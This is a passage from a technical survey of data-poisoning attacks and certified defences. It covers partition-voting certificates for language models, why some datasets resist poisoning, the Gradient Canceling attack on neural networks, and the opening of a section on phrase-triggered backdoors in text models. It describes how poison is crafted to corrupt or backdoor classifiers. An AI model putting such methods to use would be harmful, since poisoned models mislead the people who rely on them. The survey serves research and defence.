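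Certificates for individual models can also enlarge the certificate for a vote. Partition voting assumes that one flipped label is enough to control a model, which is usually far too pessimistic. Suppose ten models vote nine to one, ties go to the original winner, and changing any one model's answer takes 40 flips. The standard certificate covers four flips, but an attacker would have to change five models' answers, which takes 200 flips, so the true certificate is 199. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculated the number of flips for each model by treating very wide neural networks as a simpler kind of model, for which an exact answer is quick to compute. With this method, ten parts gave a median certificate on CIFAR-10 up to 26.5% larger than 1,000 parts did under the standard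 assumption. Fewer parts mean more data for each model, which would suit IMDB, but this result covers only flipped labels.

Other recent work narrows or extends the threat model. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) calculates upper and lower bounds on the amount of poison needed to change one prediction of a linear classifier, such as a loan decision. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) considers attackers who watch a model learn from a stream of data and adapt their poison, which could happen on a review site that continually retrains its classifier.

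### Certificates for language models

Much of the certification work on text concerns backdoors, which a later section covers. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses smoothing to defend against them, and *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) proposes a more general framework. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) compared several defences on text classifiers and found that a variant of partition voting worked best, though it needed a lot of computation.

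*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended voting from labels to generated text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the ensemble votes on each token in turn. Ghitu and Wicker distinguish an attacker who wants any change in the output from one who wants a particular harmful output, which usually takes more poison. If 100 models split 60, 35 and 5 between tokens A, B and C, an attacker can make B win by changing 13 votes. Making C win takes 29, because C has to overtake both A and B.

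The largest test used 50,000 examples of a model choosing among 150 software tools. The examples were split into 500 parts, and each part was used to fine-tune a separate copy of a one-billion-parameter language model. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble of 500 models call a different tool. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. On one graphics processor, a response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, though running the 500 models in parallel would remove most of the delay.

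Each part held only 100 examples, but each copy started from a language model already trained on a much larger collection of text. A sentiment classifier built this way might also work with 17 reviews per part, which would make a certificate against 750 planted reviews more realistic than with a bag-of-words model. But the certificate covers only the fine-tuning data. Poison in the larger collection would affect every copy that votes.

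Ghitu and Wicker also tested models with one to four billion parameters, dividing a set of human preference data between 20 copies of each model. With nine poisoned examples, basic voting could certify the first token of the response for only 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. In practice, the ensembles withstood far more poisoning. An existing attack altered a tenth of the preference data to make models mention a chosen name or topic. Its highest success rate was 49% against a single model and under 6% against the corresponding ensemble.

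## Why some datasets are easy to poison and others are not

An attacker who adds 3% poison can badly damage a spam filter but barely harms a classifier that tells ones from sevens. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, measured this difference on linear SVMs without filtering the training data. They ran the influence, KKT, min-max and 2020 model-targeted attacks and kept the most damaging result for each dataset. The poison added 2.4 percentage points of error on the MNIST ones and sevens, 2.7 on the sixes and nines, 7.9 on Dogfish and 31.9 on the Enron spam dataset. The four attacks mostly did about equally well on any one dataset.

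A classifier's error rate before an attack does not predict how much poison will raise it. On Adult, a dataset of census records, the error rate was 21.5% before the attack, and poison added only 3.2 points. When the researchers removed the 3% of Enron emails closest to the decision boundary, the error rate before the attack fell to 0.2%, but poison still added 33.1 points.

The Dogfish figure reflects errors on both the training and the test photographs. On the test photographs alone, the error rose from 0.8% to 31.8%. The attacker fitted the poison to this small test set, so Suya and colleagues consider 31.8% a poor guide to the error on new photographs.

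The digits may still be vulnerable to a stronger attack than the four weak ones. Suya and colleagues therefore worked out the best possible attack for a case simple enough to solve exactly.

### Two classes on a line

Suppose each example is a single number. Negative examples follow a bell curve centred on γ₁, and positive examples follow one centred on a higher value, γ₂. Both curves have standard deviation σ. Training sets the classifier's boundary and its weight, which can only be +1 or −1 and determines which side of the boundary is labelled positive. The attacker can give a poisoned example either label, but its value must lie between −u and u.

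Suya and colleagues proved that the attacker needs only two kinds of poison, positive examples at −u and negative examples at u. If u is large enough, the poison reverses the classifier, so that it calls the high side negative. The new error is then 1 minus the clean error. If u is too small for that, the attacker can only move the boundary by some distance s, and the error becomes

½Φ((γ₁ − γ₂ + 2s) / 2σ) + ½Φ((γ₁ − γ₂ − 2s) / 2σ),

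where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

If the class centres are at −2 and 2, with standard deviation σ = 1 and a poison fraction of ε = 3%, the clean boundary is at 0 and the clean error is 2.3%. The poison can move the boundary by about 0.12, which raises the error to 2.4%.

Reversing the classifier takes far more extreme poison. On clean data, the correct classifier has an average hinge loss of 0.08 and the reversed one 3.00. If the attacker puts half the poison at each end, every poisoned example has a loss of 1 + u under the correct classifier and zero under the reversed one. Training therefore produces the reversed classifier once 0.03 × (1 + u) exceeds 2.92, the difference between the two clean-data losses, at a u of about 96. The error then jumps to 97.7%. If the centres are at −1 and 1 instead, the classes overlap more and u only needs to be about 53.

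The sudden jump occurs because the weight is fixed. A real SVM can shrink its weights to reduce the loss on extreme poison, which brings the scores of the clean examples closer together. A small shift of the boundary then misclassifies more of them. Suya and colleagues' theorem does not cover a free weight, but when they simulated that case, the error rose gradually as u grew, and it rose more when the classes overlapped more.

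### Three measurements on real data

To apply the idea to data with many features, Suya and colleagues train a classifier on clean data and look only at the scores ⟨w,x⟩ that its weights w produce. They measure three quantities:

- The separation is the distance between the average score of the positive examples and that of the negative ones.
- The spread is the standard deviation of the scores within a class, averaged over the two classes as a variance.
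- The permitted range is the highest score that any allowed poisoned example could have, minus the lowest.

The researchers compare the separation between the average scores of positive and negative reviews with two other quantities, the spread of scores within each class and the range of scores an attacker's reviews can have. They use ratios because doubling all the classifier's weights would double all three quantities without changing any prediction. Suppose positive reviews score 1.5 on average and negative ones −1.5, with a spread of 1, and an attacker can write reviews that score anything from −150 to 150. The separation is then 3 times the spread but only 1% of the permitted range.

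| Dataset | Clean error | Points added by 3% poison | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| IMDB | 11.9% | 19.1 (with a filter) | 2.57 | 0.002 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
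| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The datasets that resist poisoning have high values in both of the last two columns. The permitted range is about four times the distance between the classes for the ones and sevens, about 100 times for Enron, and about 500 times for IMDB.

The IMDB row is weaker evidence than the others. Suya and colleagues measured the two ratios, but the attacks ran too slowly on IMDB, so they copied the error increase from Koh and colleagues, whose classifier had a filter. The damage might be greater without one. Koh and colleagues report that error rose from 11.9% to 29.2%, or 17.3 points, with the most effective of their five filters. The copied figure is a little higher, so it may come from a different filter.

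Adult fits the pattern partly because the researchers computed the ratios using only test examples that the clean model classifies correctly, reasoning that poison cannot add an error where one already exists. When they included all the test examples, Adult's ratio of separation to spread fell from 9.65 to 1.45, below IMDB's 1.95, even though Adult is one of the hardest datasets to poison. Its ratio of separation to permitted range fell only to 0.18, which still distinguishes it from the text datasets.

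A correlation across eight datasets, two of them versions of the same emails, doesn't establish a cause. Suya and colleagues therefore modified the ones-and-sevens task and repeated the attack. They first let pixels in the poisoned images reach ten times the normal maximum, which is impossible in a real image but leaves the clean data unchanged. The ratio of separation to permitted range fell from 0.23 to 0.02, and the error added by poisoning rose from 2.4 to 15.6 points.

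They then replaced images far from the boundary with copies of images close to it. The clean error stayed near 1%, but separation fell from 6.25 to 4.55 times the spread, and the added error rose to 8.1 points. The second ratio also fell, to 0.12, but the same value in the pixel test came with only 3.6 points of added error, so most of the rise probably came from the classes being closer together.

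The measurements also give an upper limit on the error. For the hinge loss it is

clean loss + ε × (1 + permitted range),

which is a looser form of the 2017 bound, calculated at the clean weights. Suya and colleagues also searched for weights that make the bound tighter. At ε = 3% they got 20.1% for the ones and sevens and 34.9% for Dogfish, whereas the best attacks reached 3.6% and 8.7%. The theory therefore does not rule out a much better attack on the digits.

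### The complaint about invalid poison

Suya and colleagues criticise the evaluations by Steinhardt and colleagues and by Koh and colleagues for "generating invalid poisoning points", but give no example or estimate of the effect. They count an example as valid if each of its features falls within a set range. A pixel must lie between 0 and 1, and a feature in Enron or Dogfish must lie between its lowest and highest values in the clean data. By the same rule, a review that used "funny" 40 times would be invalid if no genuine review used it more than 12 times.

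If some of the 750 planted reviews broke such a rule, the headline errors of 23% and 29% would overstate what an attacker could achieve with valid reviews, though the complaint alone doesn't show by how much. Some evidence suggests the effect is not large. Suya and colleagues mention that Koh and colleagues had used the same kind of range, and both IMDB attacks produced whole, non-negative word counts. Enron also remained highly vulnerable in the 2023 experiments, where 3% poison raised its error from 3.2% to 28.8% even with the sphere and slab filters in place. However, a range for each word would alone still allow fractional counts, so an email could pass this rule and still be impossible to write.

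### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wenxiao Wang, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi propose that the tolerable amount of poison is proportional to N/n, where N is the size of the training set and n is the number of clean examples that the most efficient learner needs. This is the conjecture applied to partition voting above.

The conjecture applies to each test input separately, so n, the number of examples needed to learn that input, can vary. A classifier could tolerate about ten times as much poison on an input that takes 10 examples to learn as on one that takes 100. If the amount of poison exceeds the limit, an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can both insert and remove examples can reduce any learner to guessing.

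An informal argument makes this plausible. If N/n of the N examples are poisoned, a random sample of n contains one poisoned example on average. A learner that needs n examples therefore may not get a clean set of that size.

The proofs compare pairs of hypothetical worlds, as Kearns and Li did. Suppose the correct label for an input differs between worlds A and B, but the data they generate differ by only 1% in total variation distance (the largest difference in any event's probability between the two worlds). A learner needs on the order of 100 examples to tell the worlds apart, and an attacker who changes about 1% of the training set can make data from A look exactly like data from B. The smaller the difference between the worlds' data, the more examples the learner needs and the smaller the share of poison it can tolerate.

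Wang, Levine and Feizi proved the relationship for three kinds of task. In the first, perfect features have already sorted the inputs into k groups, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to each group. That takes about k examples, and poisoning roughly 1/k of the training data defeats any learner. In the second, m inputs have unrelated labels that the learner can only memorise, so it needs about m examples, and poisoning roughly 1/m of the data defeats it. The third has bell-shaped classes in any number of dimensions. Classifying an input almost equally far from two class centres takes many examples, and a little poison can change the result. An input close to its own class centre is safer. The relationship remains a conjecture for real datasets.

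### How the two accounts fit together

Both accounts imply that well-separated classes are harder to poison, but they describe different attacks. In the proofs of the Lethal Dose Conjecture, the poison imitates data from a different but plausible distribution. It need not contain outliers, so no filter could reliably remove it. The 2023 study describes how extreme examples can affect a linear model trained in the ordinary way, and a filter does help against those examples.

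In the pixel experiment, allowing pixels of up to ten times the normal maximum multiplied the added error by more than six. The clean images were the same as before, so the number n that an efficient learner needs was also the same. The permitted range therefore affects the error of an ordinary SVM even when the conjecture predicts no change.

Suya and colleagues also argue that the conjecture overestimates indiscriminate attacks. Under the conjecture, the attacker can choose a different set of poison for each test input, but the sets that would flip two different reviews may be incompatible. The attacker can also delete clean examples, whereas Steinhardt and colleagues' attacker can only add examples. The conjecture is also hard to use for prediction, because nobody knows n for a task such as IMDB and the constant factor can matter a great deal. The two ratios take seconds to compute, but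 they apply to one learner and can only be used to rank datasets, not to predict the error.

### Tighter limits and better features

A defender can shrink the permitted range. On Enron, the sphere and slab filters raised the ratio of separation to permitted range elevenfold, from 0.01 to 0.11, but reduced the added error only from 31.9 to 25.6 points. Poison added only 6.6 points on MNIST 4–9, which has a similar ratio (0.14), probably because its classes are much further apart relative to their spread. On MNIST 1–7, with 10% poison, the same filters cut the added error from 7.7 points to 1.0 but doubled the clean error to 2.4%.

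Sites that collect text could impose simpler limits, such as a maximum length or a cap on how often one word counts. Both would narrow the range, but the attacker could still combine many words that each stay under the cap.

Better features increase the separation between classes. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish trucks from ships in CIFAR-10, using features from neural networks of varying quality. As the networks improved, the ratios of separation to spread and of separation to permitted range both rose, and the poison added less error. Each ratio had a correlation of −0.98 with the added error. In a more realistic version, which used networks that had not been trained on trucks or ships, the correlations were −0.66 for the ratio to spread and −0.90 for the ratio to permitted range. The experiment included only a few networks, and the defender needed some clean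 images to set the limits on feature values.

The Lethal Dose Conjecture leads to similar advice, since good features reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Wang, Levine and Feizi tested this by training with altered copies of each image, such as rotated or recoloured ones. On CIFAR-10, each model reached the same accuracy with half the data, and partition voting could certify predictions against about twice as much poison. On a set of German traffic signs, the models needed a quarter to a third of the data, and predictions could be certified against more than three times as much poison. These experiments support the advice but do not test whether some other defence could exceed the conjectured limit.

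When the feature extractor is trusted, an attacker can still poison the classifier on top of it, because that classifier learns from suspect data. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) examines attacks of this kind on image classifiers.

### Do better features protect text?

The evidence for text is thinner and comes mostly from studies of attacks that change labels. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* compares bag-of-words features with features from BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text. For each test text, the researchers estimated how many training labels an attacker would have to flip to change the prediction. They used their own method, RobustRange, and an older one, IP-relabel. On three of the five text datasets, the two methods gave different answers about which features are safer.

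On SST, which has 6,920 training sentences from film reviews, IP-relabel needed 67 label flips on average with bags of words and 248 with BERT. RobustRange gave 1,758 and 1,142. Switching to BERT therefore raised one count and lowered the other, and the methods' different definitions may explain much of this conflict. RobustRange searches for a classifier that mislabels the target, then counts every training label that differs from the classifier's prediction. The count includes ordinary mistakes that a clean model would also make. Features that fit the data better reduce those mistakes, so they can lower the count without making an attack easier.

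IP-relabel counts only the flips it makes, which suits this comparison better, but it requires access to the victim's model and does not always find an answer. It needed more flips with BERT on four of the five datasets, although the two training sets differed in size on one of those four. The exception was a set of student essays, where the average number of flips fell from 1,665 to 1,245. These results are modest evidence that better features make poisoning harder, and they apply only to attacks on single predictions.

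Pretrained features are not always better. With the averaged word vectors that Rosenfeld and colleagues used on IMDB, the error was about 21% even without poisoning. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses richer IMDB features from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Its defence, FLORAL, changed which training review most influenced the classifier, but the threat was again wrong labels.

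None of these experiments repeats the 2017 attack with pretrained features and 750 added reviews. The 2023 account implies that such an attack would do less damage if the features separate the classes better and the defender limits the feature values. The attacker would also find the reviews harder to write, because the language model would have to turn each one into the desired features.

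## Deep networks: how far the weakness carries over

The attacks that raised the IMDB error to 23% and 29% targeted a linear SVM. Deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of weights, were much less affected by the attacks available in 2022. With 3% poison, the best of those attacks lowered a small image network's accuracy by 1.11 percentage points. A year later, a stronger attack lowered the accuracy of the same kind of network by 9.55 points with the same amount of poison. Networks are vulnerable too, though less so than linear models in the same tests. Almost all the evidence comes from images, and nobody seems to have repeated the IMDB experiment on a neural text classifier.

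### What changes when the model is a network

An attacker can calculate which weights a linear SVM will learn, because its loss is convex. A network's loss has many minima, and the one that training reaches depends on the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Poison that would keep the weights at a bad minimum may have no effect if training never gets near it.

A network also learns its own features. In the bag-of-words SVM, a planted negative review that contains "funny" lowers that word's weight for every other review. A network can instead learn a combination of words that occurs only in the planted reviews and score that combination as negative, while still treating "funny" as before in other reviews. A large network therefore has much more freedom than a linear SVM to fit both the poison and the genuine examples.

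The attacker's calculation also becomes harder. The influence attack, which predicts how retraining would change the model, was already too slow for the 89,527 weights of the IMDB model. ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, has about 11 million. In 2017 Muñoz-González and colleagues published the back-gradient attack, which needs less computation because it traces the effect of the poison through a limited number of training steps.

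That attack had worked on a subset of MNIST with 1,000 training images. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, ran it on the full dataset with ε = 3%. It took 2,153 hours and lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network, a type designed for images, by 0.09 points. Under the min-max attack of 2017, the network's accuracy rose by 0.42 points. They also found that two older attacks, tested on the digits 1 and 7, grew weaker as the training set grew, even though the poisoned fraction stayed at 3%. Results from a few hundred images can therefore exaggerate the danger to a model that trains on tens of thousands.

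### Networks tolerate random wrong labels

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added 100 randomly labelled examples to MNIST for every clean one. Their networks still classified more than 90% of the test digits correctly. If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, about 10 in every 100 are right by chance. Adding the clean example gives about 11 correct labels out of 101, compared with about 10 for each wrong digit. The correct label is still slightly more common than any other, and a network can learn this difference if it has enough data.

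Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a general result of this kind. Suppose there are K classes, each label is wrong with probability p, and all the wrong labels are equally likely. The correct label then appears with probability 1 − p and each wrong one with probability p/(K − 1), so the correct label is the most common as long as

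p < (K − 1)/K.

As the training set grows, certain networks approach the best achievable accuracy if fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong in a ten-class task, or fewer than 50% in a two-class task.

The closest evidence on film reviews comes from Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*. They trained BERT on 21,246 IMDB reviews after flipping 20% of the labels, more than 4,000 in all. Accuracy fell only from 93.98% to 92.13% with early stopping, which meant ending training at the point where the model did best on held-out reviews. Those reviews also contained flipped labels. When they let training run until the loss levelled off, accuracy fell from 94.03% to 86.34%, because BERT eventually memorises the wrong labels. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 85.88% with early stopping and 65.05% without.

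Errors that depend on the text seem to do more harm than random ones. Zhu and colleagues also used Yorùbá news headlines labelled by simple keyword rules, which got a third of them wrong. Accuracy was about 10 points lower than with correct labels, whereas flipping 40% of the labels in a set of English news articles lowered it by about 2 points. The Yorùbá training set has only 1,340 headlines and the English one 108,000 articles, so size may explain part of the difference. *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (2023) took BERT's tolerance of random errors as established and tested only more realistic ones.

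Some simpler models share this tolerance. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, randomly changed 20% of the labels on 8,000 MNIST images. Logistic regression lost 7.05 points and a linear SVM 4.95, but a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, lost only 0.75.

These results provide little evidence about deliberate attacks, because random errors push the weights in many directions and largely cancel out, while an attacker chooses examples that all push in the same direction.

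### The 2022 attack

Older attacks improved poisoned examples one at a time. Lu and colleagues instead trained a second network, a generator, to produce all of them together. The attack works as follows:

1. Train a copy of the victim's network on clean data, and train the generator to reproduce ordinary training images.
2. Pass some training images and their labels through the generator. The output is the poison, and each image keeps its correct label.
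3. Estimate how a small change to the generator would affect the copy's loss on held-out images after retraining, and change the generator so that this loss rises.
4. Train the copy for 20 steps on the clean images and the new poison, then return to step 2.

The estimate in step 3 uses essentially the same formula as the influence attack. The generator makes the whole poisoned set in one pass, so a larger budget does not slow the attack.

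With 3% poison, the convolutional network on MNIST lost 1.11 points of accuracy, as its error rose from 0.87% to 1.98%. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 lost 5.54 points. The MNIST attack took 75 hours and the CIFAR-10 attack took 162 hours, with eight graphics processors running in parallel.

Lu and colleagues had hoped for accuracy losses far larger than the percentage of poisoned data, like the 11 points that the IMDB classifier lost with 3% poison. They also assumed that the attacker knows the training data, the type of network and the training procedure. Poison designed for logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 points. Poison designed for the convolutional network transferred better, lowering logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points.

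### Gradient Canceling

An attack may do little damage because networks resist poison or because the attack is poor. To find out which, the same three researchers measured how much damage an attacker could do by changing a network's weights directly instead of poisoning its training data. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) reports that the 2022 attack moved the convolutional network's weights by 74% of their original size and lowered its accuracy by 1.11 points. An existing method for corrupting weights moved them by only 50% and lowered accuracy by 24.78 points. Networks much less accurate than the poisoned one therefore lay closer to the clean network.

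The remaining problem was to find poison that leads training to one of these bad networks. Gradient Canceling, a refinement of the KKT attack, starts with the corrupted weights as its target and calculates the average gradient g of the clean data there. It then takes a random sample of clean images, keeps their labels, and changes their pixels in small steps to minimise

½‖g + ε·g_p‖²,

where g_p is the average gradient of the poisoned images at the same weights. At zero, the two gradients cancel. As in the KKT attack, the target stays fixed, so the attacker doesn't have to predict the outcome of retraining while improving the poison.

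The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost. The last column shows the drop from putting the target weights directly into the model. TinyImageNet is a set of 100,000 small training photographs, and ResNet-34 is a deeper version of ResNet-18.

| Model and data | Clean accuracy | 2022 attack, 3% | Gradient Canceling, 3% | Gradient Canceling, 10% | Target weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
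| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 2.79 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 70.87 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.04% | 1.50 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 20.03 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 1.11 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 24.78 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 5.54 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 21.69 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65% | 4.42 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 24.77 |

With 3% poison, every network now lost at least twice as many points as it would have if each poisoned image had caused one mistake. The danger was greater than the earlier attacks had shown. On MNIST, the networks were still more resistant than the linear model, which lost more than twice as many points as either of them.

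### The threshold for reaching a target

Gradient Canceling can reach a given set of target weights only if the poisoning budget ε is large enough. Lu and colleagues derived a threshold τ for each target. If ε is below τ, no poison can make training stop at exactly those weights.

Let s = y⟨θ,x⟩, which is positive when the model classifies an example correctly and negative when it does not. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−s)). If an attacker could multiply all the weights by slightly more than 1, every score would grow in the same proportion, and the loss on the example would change at the rate

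−s / (1 + e^s).

For a misclassified example this rate is positive, because larger weights make the model more confident in its mistake. For a correctly classified example the rate is negative, but it never falls below −0.278, which it reaches at s = 1.28. When s is close to zero, scaling the weights barely changes the score, and when s is large, the loss is already so small that it can hardly fall further.

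Training can stop at the target only if a slight change of scale leaves the total loss flat. Let c be the average rate over the clean examples at the target weights. If c is positive, the clean data pull the weights towards zero, and the poison has to balance that pull. Each poisoned example contributes at most 0.278, and there are ε of them for every clean one, so the attacker needs 0.278ε to be at least c. The threshold is therefore

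τ = c / 0.278,

or zero if c is negative.

If the target misclassifies every clean review with a score of s = −1, c is 0.73 and τ is 2.6, so the attacker would have to plant 2.6 reviews for every clean one. If the target misclassifies only 23% of the reviews with s = −1 and classifies the rest correctly with s = 1, c is slightly negative and the threshold is zero. The hinge loss has a similar limit, with 1 in place of 0.278. Least-squares regression has no threshold because the push from a single extreme example can grow without bound.

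The threshold depends on the weights themselves, so two models with the same error rate can have different thresholds. Dividing all the weights in the first example by 100 would change none of the predictions, but the clean reviews would then have s = −0.01, which lowers τ from 260% to 1.8%. At that budget, each planted review would still need s = 1.28 to balance the clean data. That score is 128 times as large as a clean review's, so a filter or a cap on word counts could easily exclude the planted review.

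Lu and colleagues confirmed on MNIST that smaller weights are easier targets. When they halved the target weights for logistic regression, 3% poison lowered accuracy by 44 points instead of 23. For the convolutional network, the drop grew from 9.55 to 12.03 points. The method can therefore cause larger drops than those in the table.

### Why the threshold guarantees less for networks

For logistic regression, an attacker with a budget above τ can always reach the target if poisoned examples may lie anywhere. The attacker puts them all at one point on the line through zero in the direction of the clean gradient. The poisoned gradient then points the opposite way, so if it balances the clean gradient's effect on the scale of the weights, it cancels the clean gradient for every weight. In a test with two features and 200 training points, Lu and colleagues could reduce accuracy from 100% to zero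 when ε was at least τ, but not when ε was smaller.

The last layer of a network is also a linear classifier, but its inputs are features that the earlier layers compute. An attacker whose budget is below the threshold for a target still can't reach it, because the poison has to cancel the last layer's gradient whatever happens in the other layers. But a large enough budget no longer guarantees success, because there may be no image with the features the attacker needs, and the same poisoned images also have to cancel the gradients of all the earlier layers. Even if all the gradients cancel, the target is only one place where training could stop, and a network that starts from new random weights may settle somewhere else.

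The reported thresholds for the targets in the table range from 98% to 248%. Lu and colleagues calculated them with the two-class formula, which matched their experiments better than the strict multi-class limit. The strict limit is about a quarter of the reported threshold for ten classes and an eleventh for TinyImageNet, but still well above 3%.

A budget of 3% therefore cannot reproduce any of these targets exactly, yet it made ResNet-18 lose 13.73 points of accuracy, compared with the 21.69 it would have lost at the target. Weights only partway to a bad target can already be bad, so a defender who calculates a high threshold for one target learns that the attacker cannot reach it, but not how much accuracy the model could lose.

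### Normal pixel values, Sever and voting

The losses in the table come from poison whose pixel values may fall outside the normal range. An attacker who has to submit ordinary image files cannot use such values. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poisoned MNIST images to the range of the clean data, the convolutional network lost 5.87 points instead of 9.55 with 3% poison. Logistic regression lost about 11 points instead of 23. They report no clipped results for CIFAR-10 or TinyImageNet, so the 13-point losses there may also overstate the damage valid images could do.

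Sever, the filter that removes examples with unusual gradients, reduced the convolutional network's accuracy loss further, from 5.87 to 4.36 points. The error was still about 5.2%, six times the clean rate. Sever had more effect on the unclipped poison, cutting the loss from 9.55 to 5.55 points. As in the Enron tests, Sever removed exactly as many examples as the attacker had added, and the attacker did not try to evade it. A version of Gradient Canceling that also limited how unusual the poisoned gradients looked might do better.

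Lu and colleagues tested partition voting with a smaller budget of 0.8%. Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by 2.77 points for a single convolutional network, 1.66 points for a vote of 1,200 networks, and 1.52 points for a vote of 3,000. But splitting the data had already reduced clean accuracy from 99.13% to 95.53% with 1,200 networks and 93.15% with 3,000. At this budget, the defence therefore reduced accuracy more than the attack did. Subtracting the losses gives about 96.4% for the undefended network under attack and 93.9% for the vote of 1,200.

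The result was different for logistic regression, which loses less accuracy when it trains on small parts of the data. Under attack, a single model was about 84% accurate, and a vote of 1,200 models was about 87% accurate. Voting also provides certificates that a single model lacks, but a defender who only wants the highest average accuracy may be better off without it.

### Poisoning a classifier on top of trusted features

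Many developers freeze a pretrained network and train only a linear layer on top of it. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked whether 3% poison in this layer's training data could do serious damage even if the attacker cannot alter the frozen network. Because the layer is a linear classifier, one might expect it to be as vulnerable as the linear classifiers in earlier attacks.

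The weakness returns if the attacker can plant features directly. On CIFAR-10, Gradient Canceling reduced accuracy from 89.71% to 53.10% this way. A real attacker, however, has to submit images, which the frozen network turns into features. With no limit on pixel values, accuracy still fell by 29.54 points, but the poisoned images looked like noise and had values about 100 times the normal size. When the attacker had to keep pixels in the normal range and stay close to real images, accuracy fell by only 2.50 points.

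The researchers then split the problem in two, first calculating the most damaging features and then searching for normal-looking images that the frozen network would turn into similar features. This raised the loss to 6.30 points while keeping pixel values in the normal range.

Features from a different dataset appeared to give less protection, largely because 181 of the 1,500 poisoned images had abnormally large pixel values. With a network pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection, the two-part attack lowered accuracy by 21.53 points, but by only 7.21 points after the researchers removed those images. For a vision transformer, a newer type of network, the drop was 6.33 points after the same check.

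A trusted feature extractor can therefore act as a barrier, but only if the defender also rejects abnormal inputs. An attacker can adjust a pixel slightly but can only add, remove or replace whole words, so the barrier might be higher for text than for images, though this is an untested guess.

### The missing experiment on text

Research on poisoned neural text classifiers has concentrated on backdoors and on labels that are wrong by accident. For example, *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) tests BERT, RoBERTa and the LSTM, an older network that reads a text word by word. In one test with 3% poison, the LSTM lost 1.3 points of ordinary accuracy. A backdoor attacker wants to keep that loss small, so the figure doesn't show how much accuracy would fall if an attacker tried to cause general errors.

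No published study appears to have tested an attack like the one on IMDB against an LSTM or BERT by adding 750 crafted reviews to its training data. The 2026 experiments by Khan and Abusager use only images and include no neural networks.

BERT's tolerance of 4,000 randomly flipped IMDB labels is not good evidence that 750 crafted reviews would do little. In image experiments, networks that withstood label flipping were still vulnerable to crafted poison. When Lu and colleagues ran a label-flipping attack on MNIST with as many poisoned images as clean ones (ε = 100%), the convolutional network lost only 0.07 points. The same type of network lost 9.55 points to Gradient Canceling, which used 3% poison with correct labels.

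## Text models that fail only on chosen phrases

From about 2019, researchers who poisoned text models shifted from lowering overall accuracy to causing errors on inputs that contain a chosen phrase. An attacker who only wants reviews of one film to be classified as positive doesn't need to change the classifier's other judgements, so the attack takes far fewer planted examples. In 2017, 750 planted reviews lowered an IMDB classifier's accuracy by 11 percentage points. In three of the four studies below, 50 to 100 planted examples made a model mislabel between half and nearly all of the texts containing a chosen phrase, while accuracy on other texts fell by at most half a percentage point.

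### Why a chosen phrase takes so little poison

In the one-word example of the KKT attack, the attacker needed 11 planted reviews to lower the weight of "funny" to −0.2, because 40 genuine reviews pushed it up. If no genuine review contained the word, only the regularisation penalty would oppose the change. At a weight of −0.2, the penalty's gradient is −4, and a single planted review that uses the word four times contributes +4, which cancels it. Making the weight large enough to outweigh every other word in a review would take more copies, but the attacker would still have no genuine reviews to counteract.

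SpamBayes had the same weakness, since poisoning changed the scores of rare words most. The IMDB collection has at most 30 reviews of any film. If an attacker planted 100 reviews naming one film, they would make up 0.4% of the training set but outnumber the genuine reviews of it by more than three to one.

Poison of this kind also conflicts less with the clean data. The 2017 attack worked by forcing the SVM to fit some genuine reviews badly. A rare phrase lets a network fit both the planted and the genuine reviews, so neither the training loss nor the test error reveals the attack.

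Researchers measure these attacks by their success rate. They take test texts from one class, insert the phrase, and calculate the share that the model puts in the class the attacker chose. A clean model makes some of these mistakes too, so a success rate of 10% means little if the classifier's ordinary error rate is also 10%.

### An unrelated sentence in IMDB reviews

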